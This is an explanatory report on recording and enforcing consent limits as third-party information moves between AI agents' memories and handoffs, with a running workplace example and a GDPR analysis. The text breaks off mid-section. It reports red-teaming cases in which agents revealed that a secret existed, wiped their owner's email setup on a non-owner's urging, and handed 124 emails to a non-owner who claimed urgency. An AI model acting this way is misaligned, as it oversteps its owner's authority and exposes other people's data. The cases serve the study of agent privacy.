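# Tracking consent as third-party information passes between cooperating AI agents

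## What is a permission attached to information?

Information that people share often comes with limits on who else may learn it, what they may use it for and how long they may keep it. People mostly rely on memory and tact to respect these limits. Software assistants built on language models now read, store and forward much of the same information, and they can retain it without the limits attached to it. Tracking consent means recording who allowed which use of a piece of information and applying that record each time the information moves, even after software has shortened it or merged it with something else.

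### Agents and other people's information

An agent is a language model that works on behalf of a person or an organisation. It chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again until it has finished the task. A tool is an outside function that the model can call, such as a calendar, a mailbox or a database. The agent both sends data to tools and receives data from them. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, points out that the arguments an agent sends to a tool often carry sensitive data from several other places.

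Memory is a store outside the text the model is currently working on. The agent writes notes there and reads them back, perhaps weeks later and for a different task.

A handoff is the message or summary by which one agent passes its work to the next. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the word only when a specialist agent takes over the conversation, and treats a specialist that helps a managing agent as a tool. The wider sense is more useful here because text about other people passes between agents in both cases. Handoffs are kept short because a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes helper agents that work through tens of thousands of tokens (fragments of words) and often return a summary of one or two thousand.

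Much of what an agent reads in a mailbox is third-party information, meaning that it is about, or came from, someone other than the agent's user. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that reach beyond their user. They call people who never operate the assistant non-users. A non-user typically has no account with the assistant and no settings to change. Researchers have paid little attention to non-users who appear only in someone else's messages and files. Such people fill 8 of the 123 roles that Chen and colleagues assigned to people in their risk cases. That figure reflects what researchers chose to study, and a glance at any inbox suggests that the situation is common.

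The subject is the person the information is about. The source is the person or system that supplied it, who may or may not be the subject. A recipient is any person, agent, tool or memory store that receives it, so an agent that saves a note to memory has already shared the information. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) asked 169 participants to each judge disclosures as a sender, subject or recipient, and their role affected how much detail or identifying information they would accept.

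### Priya's fortnight away

Priya tells her colleague Sam that she will be away for surgery from 14 to 28 March. He may give the dates to the planner who draws up the staff timetable, but he must not tell anyone the reason. The planner may use the dates only to arrange cover and may keep them only until 28 March. Sam asks his AI assistant to arrange the cover, and the assistant stores both the dates and the reason. It then messages the planner's rota agent. One of Priya's client visits falls in that fortnight, so the rota agent asks an outside firm's booking agent to move it.

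Nobody in this chain means any harm. There are still six points at which a limit can drop out:

1. Sam briefs his assistant. If he types only "Priya's having surgery, away 14 to 28 March", the limits never enter any system, and no later safeguard can recover them.
2. The assistant writes to memory. It may save both facts as one sentence, which ties something the planner may know to something the planner may not. Later tidying makes matters worse. *Voice Agents* (2026) uses the term "provenance loss" for summarising or merging that obscures a stored statement's source, its time or a later correction.
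3. The assistant reads from memory. Many memory systems rank notes by how well their content matches the request. As *MAP-Graph* (2026) observes, a score of that kind cannot reveal who may read a note or where it came from, so a search for "Priya, March" can bring up the surgery.
4. The assistant hands off to the rota agent. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, found that summaries tend to keep the facts the next agent needs and drop short phrases such as "for the scheduler only". The rota agent never sees the original conversation, so it cannot put the phrase back.
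5. The rota agent writes to the booking agent. Information now leaves the organisation, for a recipient whom Priya never mentioned.
6. The end of 28 March passes. By then copies may sit in two agents' memories and in the outside firm's mail, and a copy that arrived without its expiry date gives the holder no reason to delete it.

Summaries can also add restrictions or authorisations that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) found that a small share of handoff summaries contained some with no basis in the earlier record. A rota agent might therefore refuse to tell the planner the dates, or be told that Priya had agreed to wider sharing when she had not.

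Agents can also learn the reason for her absence without anyone forwarding it. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* describes an agent that infers a user's health status from a calendar entry and passes it to an unrelated tool. If Sam's calendar shows a visit to Priya on a surgical ward, any agent that reads the calendar can work out why she is away. A limit on the stored sentence about surgery does not by itself cover that inference.

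### Writing the limits down

A permission record is machine-readable data that specifies who allowed what use of a piece of information and within what limits, and includes some evidence that they allowed it. Priya's dates away and the reason for her absence need separate records, because a single record for "away 14 to 28 March for surgery" would have to apply the stricter limit to both. The planner would then receive neither and could not arrange cover.

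| Field | The dates | The reason |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Priya | Priya |
| Source | Priya | Priya |
| Information | Priya is away from 14 to 28 March | The absence is for surgery |
| Recipients | Sam and the rota planner, with the agents that work for them | Sam, with his assistant's store for his use alone |
| Purpose | Arranging cover | None stated beyond Sam's own knowledge |
| Expiry | End of 28 March | None stated |
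| Onward sharing | From Sam to the planner, and no further | Forbidden |
| Duties | Send the limits with every copy; delete copies after expiry | Store apart from the dates; leave out of every handoff |
| Evidence of the grant | Sam's dated note of what Priya told him | The same note |

Some of these entries go beyond Priya's words. She named Sam and the planner but did not mention software. On a strict reading, Sam broke her limit on the reason when his assistant saved it, particularly if another company runs the store. The table takes the lenient reading, which allows an agent to hold information for the one person it serves. "Only until 28 March" is also ambiguous, since it might require deleting the dates or only that the planner stop using them. A person can leave such questions open, but somebody has to choose an answer for the software's field.

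Much of this layout has a precedent in ISO/IEC's *Privacy technologies* (2023), an international specification for consent records that was under revision in July 2026. DPVCG's *Consent Records and Receipts as per ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 using DPV*, an implementation guide from a community group that maintains a data privacy vocabulary, lists the fields. Purpose, type of personal data, third-party recipients, retention period and method of withdrawal are mandatory, while the collection method, the closest field to a source, is optional. The specification is designed for an organisation that shows people a privacy notice and logs their answers, but Priya saw no notice. To withdraw consent, she has to tell Sam, who must then reach every copy. DPVCG also warns that a consent record does not by itself establish that the consent was valid. This applies even more to Priya's records, because their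 only evidence is Sam's account of a conversation.

W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2*, a web standard for expressing policies about the use of content, defines terms for these rules. A permission is the ability to perform an action on an asset, a prohibition is the inability to do so, and a duty is an obligation to perform an agreed action. Constraints can limit any of these. Priya's dates carry a permission with constraints on purpose and time, plus a duty to delete them, while her reason carries a prohibition on passing it on. Both the permission and the prohibition have to be explicit, since an empty field could mean either that Priya objected or that nobody asked her.

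### Consent, permission, authority and access

Everyday speech runs together four things that a system for tracking consent has to keep apart.

Consent is the subject's agreement to a use of information about them. Many existing mechanisms treat it as a single event in which one person agrees to one service's purpose. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty experts, argues that this suits agents badly. In its example, an agent fails to book one restaurant and moves on to another, but the first provider already has the user's address. It also raises the question of whose consent should govern when an agent's actions affect bystanders who never dealt with it, which is roughly Priya's position. Technical writing can also use the word in a different sense. *Anumati* (2026) proposes a "ConsentRecord" in which one agent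 logs whether it understood and accepted another agent's policy, which is separate from what a person like Priya wants.

Permission is what a source allows a recipient to do with the information it supplied. Priya gives both consent and permission, because she is both subject and source. If her partner had told Sam about the surgery instead, the partner could have set limits as the source, even though Priya had consented to nothing. Computer-security teams already work with source permission. Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a scheme of colour labels for sensitive reports, a recipient must get explicit permission from the source to share a report more widely than its label allows.

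Delegated authority is the authority a user gives an agent to act for them. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with accounts on online platforms, defines it as a revocable right, limited in scope, and holds that it does not let the agent do anything the user could not. By the same reasoning, Sam cannot authorise his assistant to tell a client about the surgery, because he may not tell the client himself.

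Access is what a computer system lets an account read or do. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) recommends reusing existing access rules for agents, for instance by letting an employee's assistant inherit the employee's rights to documents. An organisation then doesn't have to write its rules twice. But the assistant inherits only the ability to open Sam's notes, not Sam's promise to Priya. An agent can also have permission without access. The rota planner is allowed to know the dates but can't open the notes that contain them.

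Security engineers tend to use "permission" for an entry in a system's access rules. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, similarly define it as a unit of policy that represents one allowed operation. They use the word differently from this report but agree on the main point, that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it.

The rota agent's message to the booking agent shows the gap. The rota agent has access to the dates, because Sam's assistant sent them. It also has a valid credential for the mail system and delegated authority from the planner to sort out any client visits that clash with absences. But the record for the dates allows no sharing beyond the planner, so the agent may not write "Priya is away until 28 March" to the outside firm, even though the mail system will deliver the message. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar case,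 in which a user approves sending one summary to one person and the software turns that approval into a general right to send mail. The mail service then checks the credential correctly but cannot check the recipient. They propose that, across the whole system, the software should make possible only effects that the approved policy allows.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) explains why a credential check cannot catch this. It separates a delegation graph, which records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, from a provenance graph, which records where content came from and where it can flow. The rota agent's delegation graph goes back only as far as the planner, and only the provenance graph leads through Sam to Priya. The paper argues that a system should consult both graphs whenever an agent calls a tool. Priya's case supports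 this, because she delegated nothing and a check on delegation alone would miss her.

The rota agent can still do its job by asking the firm to move the visit into April without naming Priya or giving a reason, which the existing record allows. If the firm insists on an explanation, the agent must ask Priya, through Sam, for a wider permission. Zhou and Zhang recommend that agents in general first look for a plan that fits the authority already granted, and request more only when no such plan exists.

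Three research traditions supply parts of a solution. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, helps judge whether a transfer is appropriate when nobody stated a limit, as with the outside firm that Priya never thought of. Information flow control uses labels to keep limits in force while software combines and rewrites data, as when the assistant merges the dates with the reason. Usage control covers what a recipient may and must do after delivery. Its sticky policies stay attached to every copy, including those that should be deleted by 29 March.

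## Whose permission counts when information is about someone else?

Priya told Sam about her surgery herself, so she was both subject and source, and Sam had only one person's wishes to follow. Much third-party information reaches an agent less directly. Suppose instead that Priya's partner told Sam and said he could tell the team, but Priya would rather nobody else at work found out. Sam asks his assistant to message the team and organise a get-well card.

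The message may mention surgery if the decision belongs to the source or the agent's user, but not if it belongs to the subject. If everyone who legitimately knows about the surgery holds that information jointly, the answer depends on how Priya, her partner and Sam settle a disagreement. Each rule works well in some cases and badly in others. The most workable arrangement puts the subject's refusal ahead of the wishes of the source and the user, lets the source add limits, and keeps a few exceptions that neither subject nor source can block.

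### The subject decides

Priya has a strong claim because she bears most of the consequences if her colleagues find out. Her claim also fits the ordinary meaning of privacy. *Repacking 'Privacy' for a Networked World*, a review of how researchers use the word, describes control over the flow of personal data as perhaps its most common-sense meaning, often credited to the legal scholar Alan Westin. On this view the get-well card is an easy case, and the assistant leaves out the surgery whatever Priya's partner said.

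The rule needs an exception for emergencies. If Priya collapses at her desk in April and a paramedic asks about recent operations, Sam should answer. Medicine makes a comparable exception. According to *Malpractice Claims and Ethical Issues in Prison Health Care*, doctors may disclose without consent mainly when a patient poses a significant danger to themselves or others, and should first define the problem and compare the options.

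This rule works even less well for reports of misconduct. Suppose a colleague tells the personnel department that Priya has falsified her expenses. A system that needed her permission to forward the report would let the accused person block any complaint. Priya still has an interest in a fair hearing, and data-protection law gives the subjects of such reports some rights, but she should not be able to veto the report.

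Information sometimes has more than one subject. Researchers use the term interdependent privacy when one person's privacy depends on what other people decide to share. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models protect personal information in such situations, gives several examples: genetic data can support inferences about relatives, a contact list exposes the social connections of everyone on it, and one person's location can reveal a companion's. If Priya's surgery followed a genetic test, the result might also reveal something about her sister's health. A rule that the subject decides would then leave unclear which sister's permission is needed. Requiring both to agree would let one stop the other from showing the result to her own doctor, while accepting either's permission alone would let one expose the other.

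### The source decides

The source often knows the conditions under which the information was first shared, and is usually easier for an agent to find than the person it is about. For example, an email has a known sender but may identify the person it discusses only by first name. Sources also stop sharing information when recipients ignore the limits they set. The colleague who reported Priya's expenses might never have come forward without a promise that Priya would not learn who complained.

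This rule works worst for gossip. Suppose someone overhears Priya on the phone to the hospital and tells Sam about it, adding that he can pass it on. Sam's assistant could create a permission record with a named source, a broad permission and dated evidence, but the record would show nothing about what Priya accepts. People who spread gossip can still feel that it belongs to them. *Conceptualization and Operationalization* (Petronio and Child, 2020), a review of research on how people manage private information, describes a study of a gossip forum where users watermarked the images they shared. A watermark may help show who posted a picture, but it isn't evidence that the person in the picture agreed.

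Priya's partner has a better claim than the eavesdropper. The partner learned of the surgery legitimately, will probably care for Priya afterwards, and may need to talk to friends about it. That is a reason to give the partner some say, but hardly enough to let the partner decide what Priya's colleagues know.

### Everyone who legitimately knows it holds it jointly

The communication scholar Sandra Petronio developed the best-known account of shared private information, communication privacy management theory. Petronio and Reierson, in *Regulating the Privacy of Confidentiality*, set out its six principles:

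1. People believe that they own their private information.
2. They therefore believe that they have a right to control it.
3. They exercise control through privacy rules, based on criteria that matter to them.
4. When they tell someone, that person becomes a co-owner of the information.
5. Ideally, the co-owners then agree on rules for telling third parties.
6. People often fail to negotiate these rules well, so control sometimes breaks down. Petronio calls the disruption turbulence.

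A co-owner takes on responsibility for the information, and the original owner usually expects to keep control of it. They need to agree on three kinds of rules. Linkage rules cover who else may know, and Priya set one when she allowed Sam to tell the planner. Permeability rules cover how much those people may learn, and the planner may learn the dates but not the reason. Ownership rules cover how far a co-owner may use their own judgement. Priya left Sam almost no room for judgement, whereas someone who says "tell whoever you trust" (an example from Petronio and Child) leaves a lot.

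Co-owners do not necessarily have an equal say. Petronio and Reierson call a confidant a shareholder if the owner trusts that person to keep the information as the owner would. A stakeholder learns the information because the owner needs something done, as a bank learns about a customer's finances. Sam is close to a shareholder, while the planner is a stakeholder with no claim on the dates beyond what the timetable requires.

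Joint holding makes most sense when a fact is about more than one person. In *Communication Privacy Management Theory*, Petronio, Child and Hall imagine a dispute between Jamie, who has a sexually transmitted infection, and Quinn, Jamie's only partner. Quinn tells other people about their conversation, and Jamie is then mocked on Twitter. Quinn's defence is that it is Quinn's health too. This has some force, since Jamie can hardly forbid Quinn to discuss Quinn's own health, but it doesn't justify naming Jamie.

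Co-ownership doesn't fully settle who may authorise a disclosure, though. The theory describes what people believe about their information and how they negotiate, but gives no rule for breaking a deadlock. If any co-owner may release the information, one careless person can expose Priya's secret. If all must agree, Priya needs Sam's consent to announce her own operation. Petronio and Reierson suggest that the original owner "may carry some weight" in setting the terms, which is sensible but too vague for software to apply.

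An agreement among the people who know can also protect the wrong person. In families where a child suffers sexual abuse, the abuser often depends on a rule of silence that the rest of the family obeys. Software that enforced the group's rules would enforce that silence too. Petronio and colleagues discuss a less extreme case, in which someone who is sometimes suicidal tells friends and asks them not to tell others. The friends may not feel bound by that request, and one may decide that the person's safety matters more.

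People do not reliably keep to these rules even without such pressures. Petronio and Child report that research is inconsistent on whether recipients follow them. Petronio and Reierson cite a study which found that relatives were the people most likely to reveal a child's medical condition without the parents' permission. The same chapter quotes a patient who changed doctors and was surprised that the new one could open old test results on a computer without asking. The new doctor had access and used it, a kind of turbulence that agents could make common. People who expect such breaches may say less. Another patient hid an old, successfully treated infection from a new doctor for fear of being judged. Priya might likewise give Sam no reason next time, and perhaps very little notice.

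It is doubtful that an agent can be a co-owner, because co-owners negotiate and answer to the person who confided in them. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots and found that they confided in the chatbots much as they would in a friend, while many felt uncertain or powerless about what the company behind the chatbot did with their data. The confidant was hard to separate from the data-collecting system. Something similar happens when Sam briefs his assistant, except that Priya is not in the conversation. It seems safer to treat the assistant as a recipient that must keep Sam's promises, and to leave the responsibility with Sam.

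### The agent's user decides

Most assistants already come close to this rule. Chen and colleagues point out that standard chat formats put all human input into a single "user" role, which leaves no obvious place for a second person with different wishes. This arrangement has advantages, since the user is the person the agent can ask and usually the one responsible for what it does. An agent that took orders from anyone who wrote to it would also be easy to abuse.

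*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong when the user has no say. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to provoke failures in agents that had their own email accounts, lasting memory and extensive control of the computers they ran on. A researcher named Natalie emailed a fictional password to Ash, an agent that belonged to her colleague Chris, and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash agreed, within limits, but then revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was. Natalie then asked it to delete the email.

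The agent had no tool for deleting messages. When Natalie kept pressing, it offered to reset the entire email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved, and confirmed when it checked with her. The reset wiped the agent's local email setup, which Chris then had to reinstall by hand, but the email containing the secret was still on the provider's server, where Chris could see it. The next day Chris asked the agent to summarise the previous day and post about it, and it published a long account that revealed that the secret existed.

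Shapira and colleagues describe a choice between obedience to the owner and secrecy on behalf of a non-owner, although they do not claim that this conflict caused the behaviour. The duties were compatible here. The agent had to keep the password secret for Natalie, and it had to keep Chris's email account working and consult him before any drastic change. It could have asked Chris about the reset without revealing the password, or asked Natalie to change the password, as the paper suggests. As the source, Natalie could limit what the agent disclosed, but she had no authority over Chris's email. One incident cannot show how often agents behave like this, but it does show why a source's limit should restrict only disclosure.

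Giving Chris the only say would have saved his email setup, but it would also have entitled him to read Natalie's password on request. The general problem is that users get the benefit of sharing while someone else bears much of the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the get-well card benefits Sam by 5 and harms Priya by 8, and that Sam, a considerate colleague, gives her harm half weight. He goes ahead because 5 is more than 4, leaving the two of them 3 worse off overall. *If You Can't Beat them, Join them* (2017) recounts a similar result from an early model of interdependent privacy, a game with two players and one app. Rational users who cared about their friends' well-being might still adopt apps that invaded their friends' privacy.

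Companies can make this worse by leaving the whole matter to the user. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) examined the privacy policies of 20 video doorbells and smart cameras. Some vendors acknowledged that their products record passers-by, but only in disclaimers that shifted responsibility for those people's data to the device's owner. Unlike a passer-by, who may notice a doorbell camera, Priya has no way of noticing Sam's assistant.

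*IDP-Bench* draws on a framework with three steps, in which people realise that data is flowing, recognise that someone else has a stake in it, and then respect that stake. Delegation makes the first step harder, since Sam may never read the message his assistant sends. The paper also cites research in which greater awareness of the consequences led people to disclose less about others. A short prompt before sending, asking whether Priya has agreed to have her surgery mentioned, might therefore do some good with little inconvenience.

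### How well can one person judge for another?

It would matter less that users decide if they could predict what subjects would accept. Guo and colleagues provide some evidence on whether they can. They assigned each of their 169 US participants to one role (sender, subject or recipient) and told them that either a person or that person's AI agent was doing the sharing. Each participant judged ten scenarios from a pool of 60, all based on disclosures that break accepted norms. For every scenario, they accepted or rejected nine versions of a message, which combined three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. In one scenario, the mildest version mentioned only that "a friend of mine" was settling into a healthier routine, while the most revealing named her and the support group she attended.

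The study produced 1,650 sets of nine judgements. In 72% of them, the participant accepted some versions and rejected others, so a single yes or no would have missed most people's position. Overall acceptance did not differ significantly between senders, recipients and subjects (the people the information was about). When the information was about someone other than the sender, people accepted less as the messages became more identifiable. The slope of that decline, in log-odds, was 1.55 for senders and 1.01 for recipients. The slope for subjects was almost the same as for senders, which is surprising because the researchers had reviewed work suggesting that subjects are the most protective.

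That result is only weak support for leaving the decision to users, because individuals disagreed a great deal. Two people given the same scenario, role and type of sharing agreed on an average of only 59% of the nine versions, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing coins. A typical sender may be about as cautious as a typical subject, but Sam could easily guess wrong about Priya.

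People were less tolerant of identifying details when an agent shared the information, whether it was about the sender or someone else, but they did not reject disclosure in general. In an exploratory analysis of scenarios about someone else, recipients' acceptance of fully identifiable messages fell by 13 to 15 percentage points when an agent did the sharing. Their acceptance of the more detailed messages without identifiers rose by 14 to 16 points. Subjects, the people the information was about, showed no significant shift. Participants responded to written scenarios and may react differently when a real agent writes about them. Still, the findings support the rota agent's plan to ask the outside firm to move the client visit without naming Priya.

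Guo and colleagues argue that an agent's user should not be the sole authority, especially in sensitive or high-stakes situations, but they leave open how an agent should reconcile conflicting wishes. Other research offers little help with people like Priya. Chen and colleagues found that studies rarely cover them, and also reviewed how researchers had responded to 118 risk cases. Researchers had implemented or tested a response in 32 cases, only proposed one in 70, and offered none in the other 16. Those figures cover every kind of multi-person risk, including mix-ups between people who share an assistant.

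### Putting the claims in order

An agent can start with the limits set by the subject and the source, and share only where both allow it. Priya permits only Sam to know about the surgery, while her partner permits Sam and the whole team. Only Sam is on both lists, so the message about the card cannot mention the surgery. Sam may narrow that list but cannot widen it. If Priya has expressed no view, the assistant cannot assume she consents and has to ask her through Sam or fall back on social norms.

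A source's limits should bind only the people who learned through that source. If Priya later tells the whole team herself, Sam may rely on what she said, even if her partner had asked him to keep quiet. The colleague who reported the expenses is also a subject, because the identity of the person who complained is information about that colleague. The colleague can therefore refuse to let Priya know who complained. The allegation and the colleague's name need separate permission records, just as Priya's dates and her reason do.

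Emergency disclosures and misconduct reports have to be exempt from this scheme, because requiring the subject's agreement would block them. An organisation can define the exceptions in advance and limit each to a specific recipient, such as a paramedic or an investigator. A person should decide when an exception applies, because an agent that could declare an emergency by itself could be tricked into doing so. In another case from Shapira and colleagues, a researcher told an agent he did not own that time was running out, and the agent handed over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him.

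Genetic data does not fit this order well. If sharing it required joint agreement, Priya's sister could stop Priya from sharing her result with her own doctor. A reasonable compromise is to let Priya decide alone about her own care but require her sister's agreement for wider uses. The permission record would then list the sister as a second subject, so an agent told to upload the full result to a family-history website would have grounds to stop and ask.

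## What does data-protection law require when information is passed on?

Data-protection law sets rules for who is responsible for each use of Priya's information, what legal grounds allow that use, and what the responsible organisation must tell her. It does not rank the wishes of Priya, her partner and Sam. In the European Union the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, and the UK has a closely related version. Suppose that Priya, Sam and the outside firm are all in the EU.

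### Where the law starts to apply

The GDPR covers information about an identifiable living person when a computer processes it or when it belongs in an organised filing system. It does not cover most conversation. In *Endemol Shine Finland* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that speaking can count as processing, but that the regulation applies only if the information is in a filing system or meant for one. Priya's chat with Sam is therefore probably not covered, but Sam's typed request to his assistant can be, because a computer processes it.

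Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts an individual's "purely personal or household activity". The preamble gives correspondence and address books as examples, and adds that the companies supplying the tools are still covered. If Sam asks his own assistant to remind him to visit Priya in hospital, he has no duties under the GDPR, but the assistant's maker does.

Three judgments, all on the same exemption in the law that preceded the GDPR, show how narrow it is:

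- In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer put up a web page about her colleagues, one of whom had injured her foot and was working half-time. The exemption did not apply, because anyone on the internet could read the page. The Court also held that the remark about the foot was health data.
- In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech homeowner whose windows had been broken installed a camera that also filmed the public footpath. He lost the exemption because the camera looked beyond his own property, although the Court noted that protecting his home might still justify the filming.
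- In *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), door-to-door preachers kept notes on the people they visited. Their activity reached outside the private sphere, and the religious community that organised it shared responsibility for the notes even if it never saw them.

Arranging cover is work, so Sam's request falls outside the exemption even if he pays for the assistant himself. The get-well card is harder to classify, because a message from Sam to three friends looks like private correspondence, while a post to a channel that thousands of employees can read has more in common with Lindqvist's page. An assistant that chooses the channel itself could take Sam outside the exemption without his noticing.

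An older debate about email produced a sensible test. In *An Assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, Van Hoboken and colleagues (2017) advised the European Parliament on a bill that the European Commission abandoned in 2025. They suggested a household exception only for processing that a user specifically requests, and only if the processing does not disproportionately affect other people or enable further uses. Sam's hospital reminder would meet these conditions, but an assistant that searched his mail to build profiles of his friends would not.

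### Who is responsible at each step

A controller decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and must follow the controller's documented instructions. Both must be people or organisations, so an AI agent is neither, and responsibility falls on whoever deploys or runs it. The table assumes that Priya's employer supplies both Sam's assistant and the rota agent through outside vendors.

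| Step | Controller | Processor |
|---|---|---|
| Sam briefs his assistant, which saves a note | The employer | The assistant's vendor |
| The assistant hands off to the rota agent | The employer | The vendors of both agents |
| The rota agent writes to the booking agent | The employer for sending; the outside firm for what it does next | Each side's vendor |
| 28 March passes | The employer and the firm, each for its own copies | The vendors, on instruction |

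A vendor that uses Sam's notes to train its own model has chosen its own purpose and becomes a controller for that use. An employee like Sam normally acts as part of the employer when doing its work, but he may become a controller himself if he uses a private assistant against company rules. This depends largely on whose purpose he was serving and what the employer tolerated.

An agent system also needs to track handoffs between individual agents, but the GDPR defines a "recipient" as a person or organisation. A handoff between two agents on the employer's own servers therefore has no new recipient. The employer must still limit access inside the organisation, but the rules about disclosure barely cover the step where Priya's limits are likely to disappear.

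### Consent is one ground among six

Article 6 requires every use of personal data to rest on at least one of six grounds:

1. the subject's consent
2. a contract with the subject
3. a legal obligation
4. someone's vital interests
5. a public task
6. the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the subject's interests override them

Valid consent is a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the subject's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative act. The controller must be able to prove that the subject gave it. Silence does not count as consent, and in *Planet49* (2019) the Court held that a pre-ticked box on a website does not count either.

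Priya's "you can tell the planner" is specific and clear, but her employer would be unwise to rely on it as consent, because regulators doubt that employees can usually refuse their employer freely. The employer would more likely cite its legitimate interest in running a staff timetable. It could then tell the planner her dates even if she objected, provided that its interest outweighed hers. Her instructions would still matter, because the balance takes account of what she could reasonably expect, and Article 21 lets her object on grounds relating to her situation. A use that she accepted may also be unlawful, for instance if her acceptance was not freely given.

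The reason for her absence has stronger protection. Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless a further condition applies, such as explicit consent or a need under employment law. The assistant's note about surgery must meet one of these conditions as well as having an Article 6 ground. Article 9 can also cover data that reveals sensitive information only by inference. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the Court held that publishing a partner's name could reveal someone's sexual orientation and so fell under the stricter rules. By the same reasoning, a calendar entry for a surgical ward may be health data even if it doesn't mention an operation.

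Sending someone a message does not mean consenting to whatever their software does with it. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues asked lawmakers to state this explicitly and to protect people who are only mentioned in an email. A permission record should therefore store the legal ground separately from the subject's wishes. Priya's consent and her employer's legitimate interest permit different things and end in different ways.

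### New purposes and the duty to tell Priya

Under Article 5(1)(b), a controller must collect data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. If neither consent nor a suitable law covers a new purpose, Article 6(4) lists five things to consider:

- the link between the old and new purposes
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between subject and controller
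- how sensitive the data is
- the possible consequences for the subject
- safeguards such as encryption

Moving the client visit is closely linked to arranging cover, and the dates are not very sensitive, so the employer could argue that telling the outside firm "Priya is away" is compatible with the original purpose, or even part of it, although Priya allowed no sharing beyond the planner. But Article 5(1)(c) limits data to what the purpose requires, which favours a request that doesn't mention her. A manager who reused the dates to decide whom to make redundant would have a much weaker case, because that purpose is remote from arranging cover and the consequences for Priya are serious.

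Hong Kong applies a similar rule to private individuals. *Privacy Commissioner’s Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases Involving Misuse* (2026), a notice from the territory's privacy regulator (PCPD), describes three cases in which domestic workers gave lenders their employers' names, addresses and phone numbers when applying for loans. The workers had good reason to know these details, but the regulator found that using them in loan applications was a new purpose that needed the employers' express consent, and it sent warning letters. An agent with access to its user's contacts could make the same mistake while filling in a form.

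Article 14 applies when an organisation gets personal data from a source other than the person concerned. If the booking agent receives Priya's name and dates, the outside firm must tell her who it is, why it holds them, on what legal ground, for how long and from what source, among other things. It must do so within a month, or by the time it first contacts her or passes the data on, if that is sooner. There are exceptions, including where she already has the information or where telling her would take disproportionate effort. A firm might well claim the second exception if it holds only a single diary entry.

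Information that an agent infers is also covered. In *Másdi* (2024), the Court treated data that a controller generates from other people's data as data not obtained from the subject. An employer whose agent infers Priya's surgery from Sam's calendar therefore has to consider whether it owes her notice of the inference. If the agent does not record the sources of its conclusions, the employer may never realise that it might owe her notice.

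None of this obliges the employer to pass on Priya's limits, because the GDPR contains no general rule that a sender must attach the data subject's conditions to the data. The outside firm has its own duties as a controller, but it could comply with Article 14 and never learn that Priya meant the dates to go no further than the planner.

### Taking consent back

Article 7(3) lets people withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Uses made before the withdrawal remain lawful. If no other legal ground for using the data applies, Article 17 entitles the person to have it erased. Withdrawal has much less effect when the employer never relied on consent, and payroll may have to keep Priya's dates regardless of what she told Sam.

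Two provisions deal with copies. Article 19 requires a controller that erases, corrects or restricts data to tell every recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Article 17(2) requires a controller that has made data public to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform other controllers that the data subject wants links and copies erased.

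In *Proximus* (2022), a Belgian phone subscriber asked Proximus to leave his number out of its directories, and Proximus changed his listing. His own phone company later sent an update that did not mark the number as confidential, and Proximus published it again. The Court held that where several controllers rely on one consent, a person can withdraw it by telling any of them. Proximus then had to report the withdrawal to the company that had supplied the data and to those it had passed the data on to. This reasoning suits chains of agents well because it requires a refusal to be passed both up and down the chain.

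Notice of an erasure may still not reach every company that holds the data. Article 19 requires the employer to notify the outside firm, but the firm may have its own ground for keeping the data, and it must notify the companies it passed the data to only if it erases its copy. The article also does not cover what happens when a date passes. After 28 March, each controller must judge whether it still needs the dates, under the rule in Article 5(1)(e) against keeping data longer than necessary. Removing them from an agent's memory is a separate technical problem.

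Priya can at least find out where her data went. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court held that people who ask are normally entitled to the identities of the actual recipients, not just categories such as "business partners". A controller can provide those identities only if its agents logged who received the data.

### Proposed changes in the EU

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would amend several parts of the GDPR. Information would not count as personal for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. Scientific research would automatically count as a compatible purpose. A new article would recognise legitimate interests as a possible ground for developing and operating AI systems, and give people an unconditional right to object. Priya could use that right only if she knew that an agent held her information.

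The proposal would not change the articles on the household exemption, notice to people whose data came from another source, withdrawal of consent, or informing recipients about erasure. It also has no effect until the Parliament and the member states agree on a text. Lawmakers moved faster on the separate AI Act. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, report that the Council gave final approval in June 2026 to delaying the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. They also find that the Act deals poorly with agents that carry personal data between private and professional settings. For now, Priya's protection comes mostly from the GDPR.

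### A rule that travels with the record

US rules on substance-use treatment records, known as 42 CFR Part 2, take a different approach. They cover federally assisted programmes that diagnose or treat addiction, whose patients might avoid treatment if employers or the police could learn of it. Suppose Priya works in the United States, is absent for treatment at such a clinic, and signs a consent allowing the clinic to confirm her dates to the personnel department.

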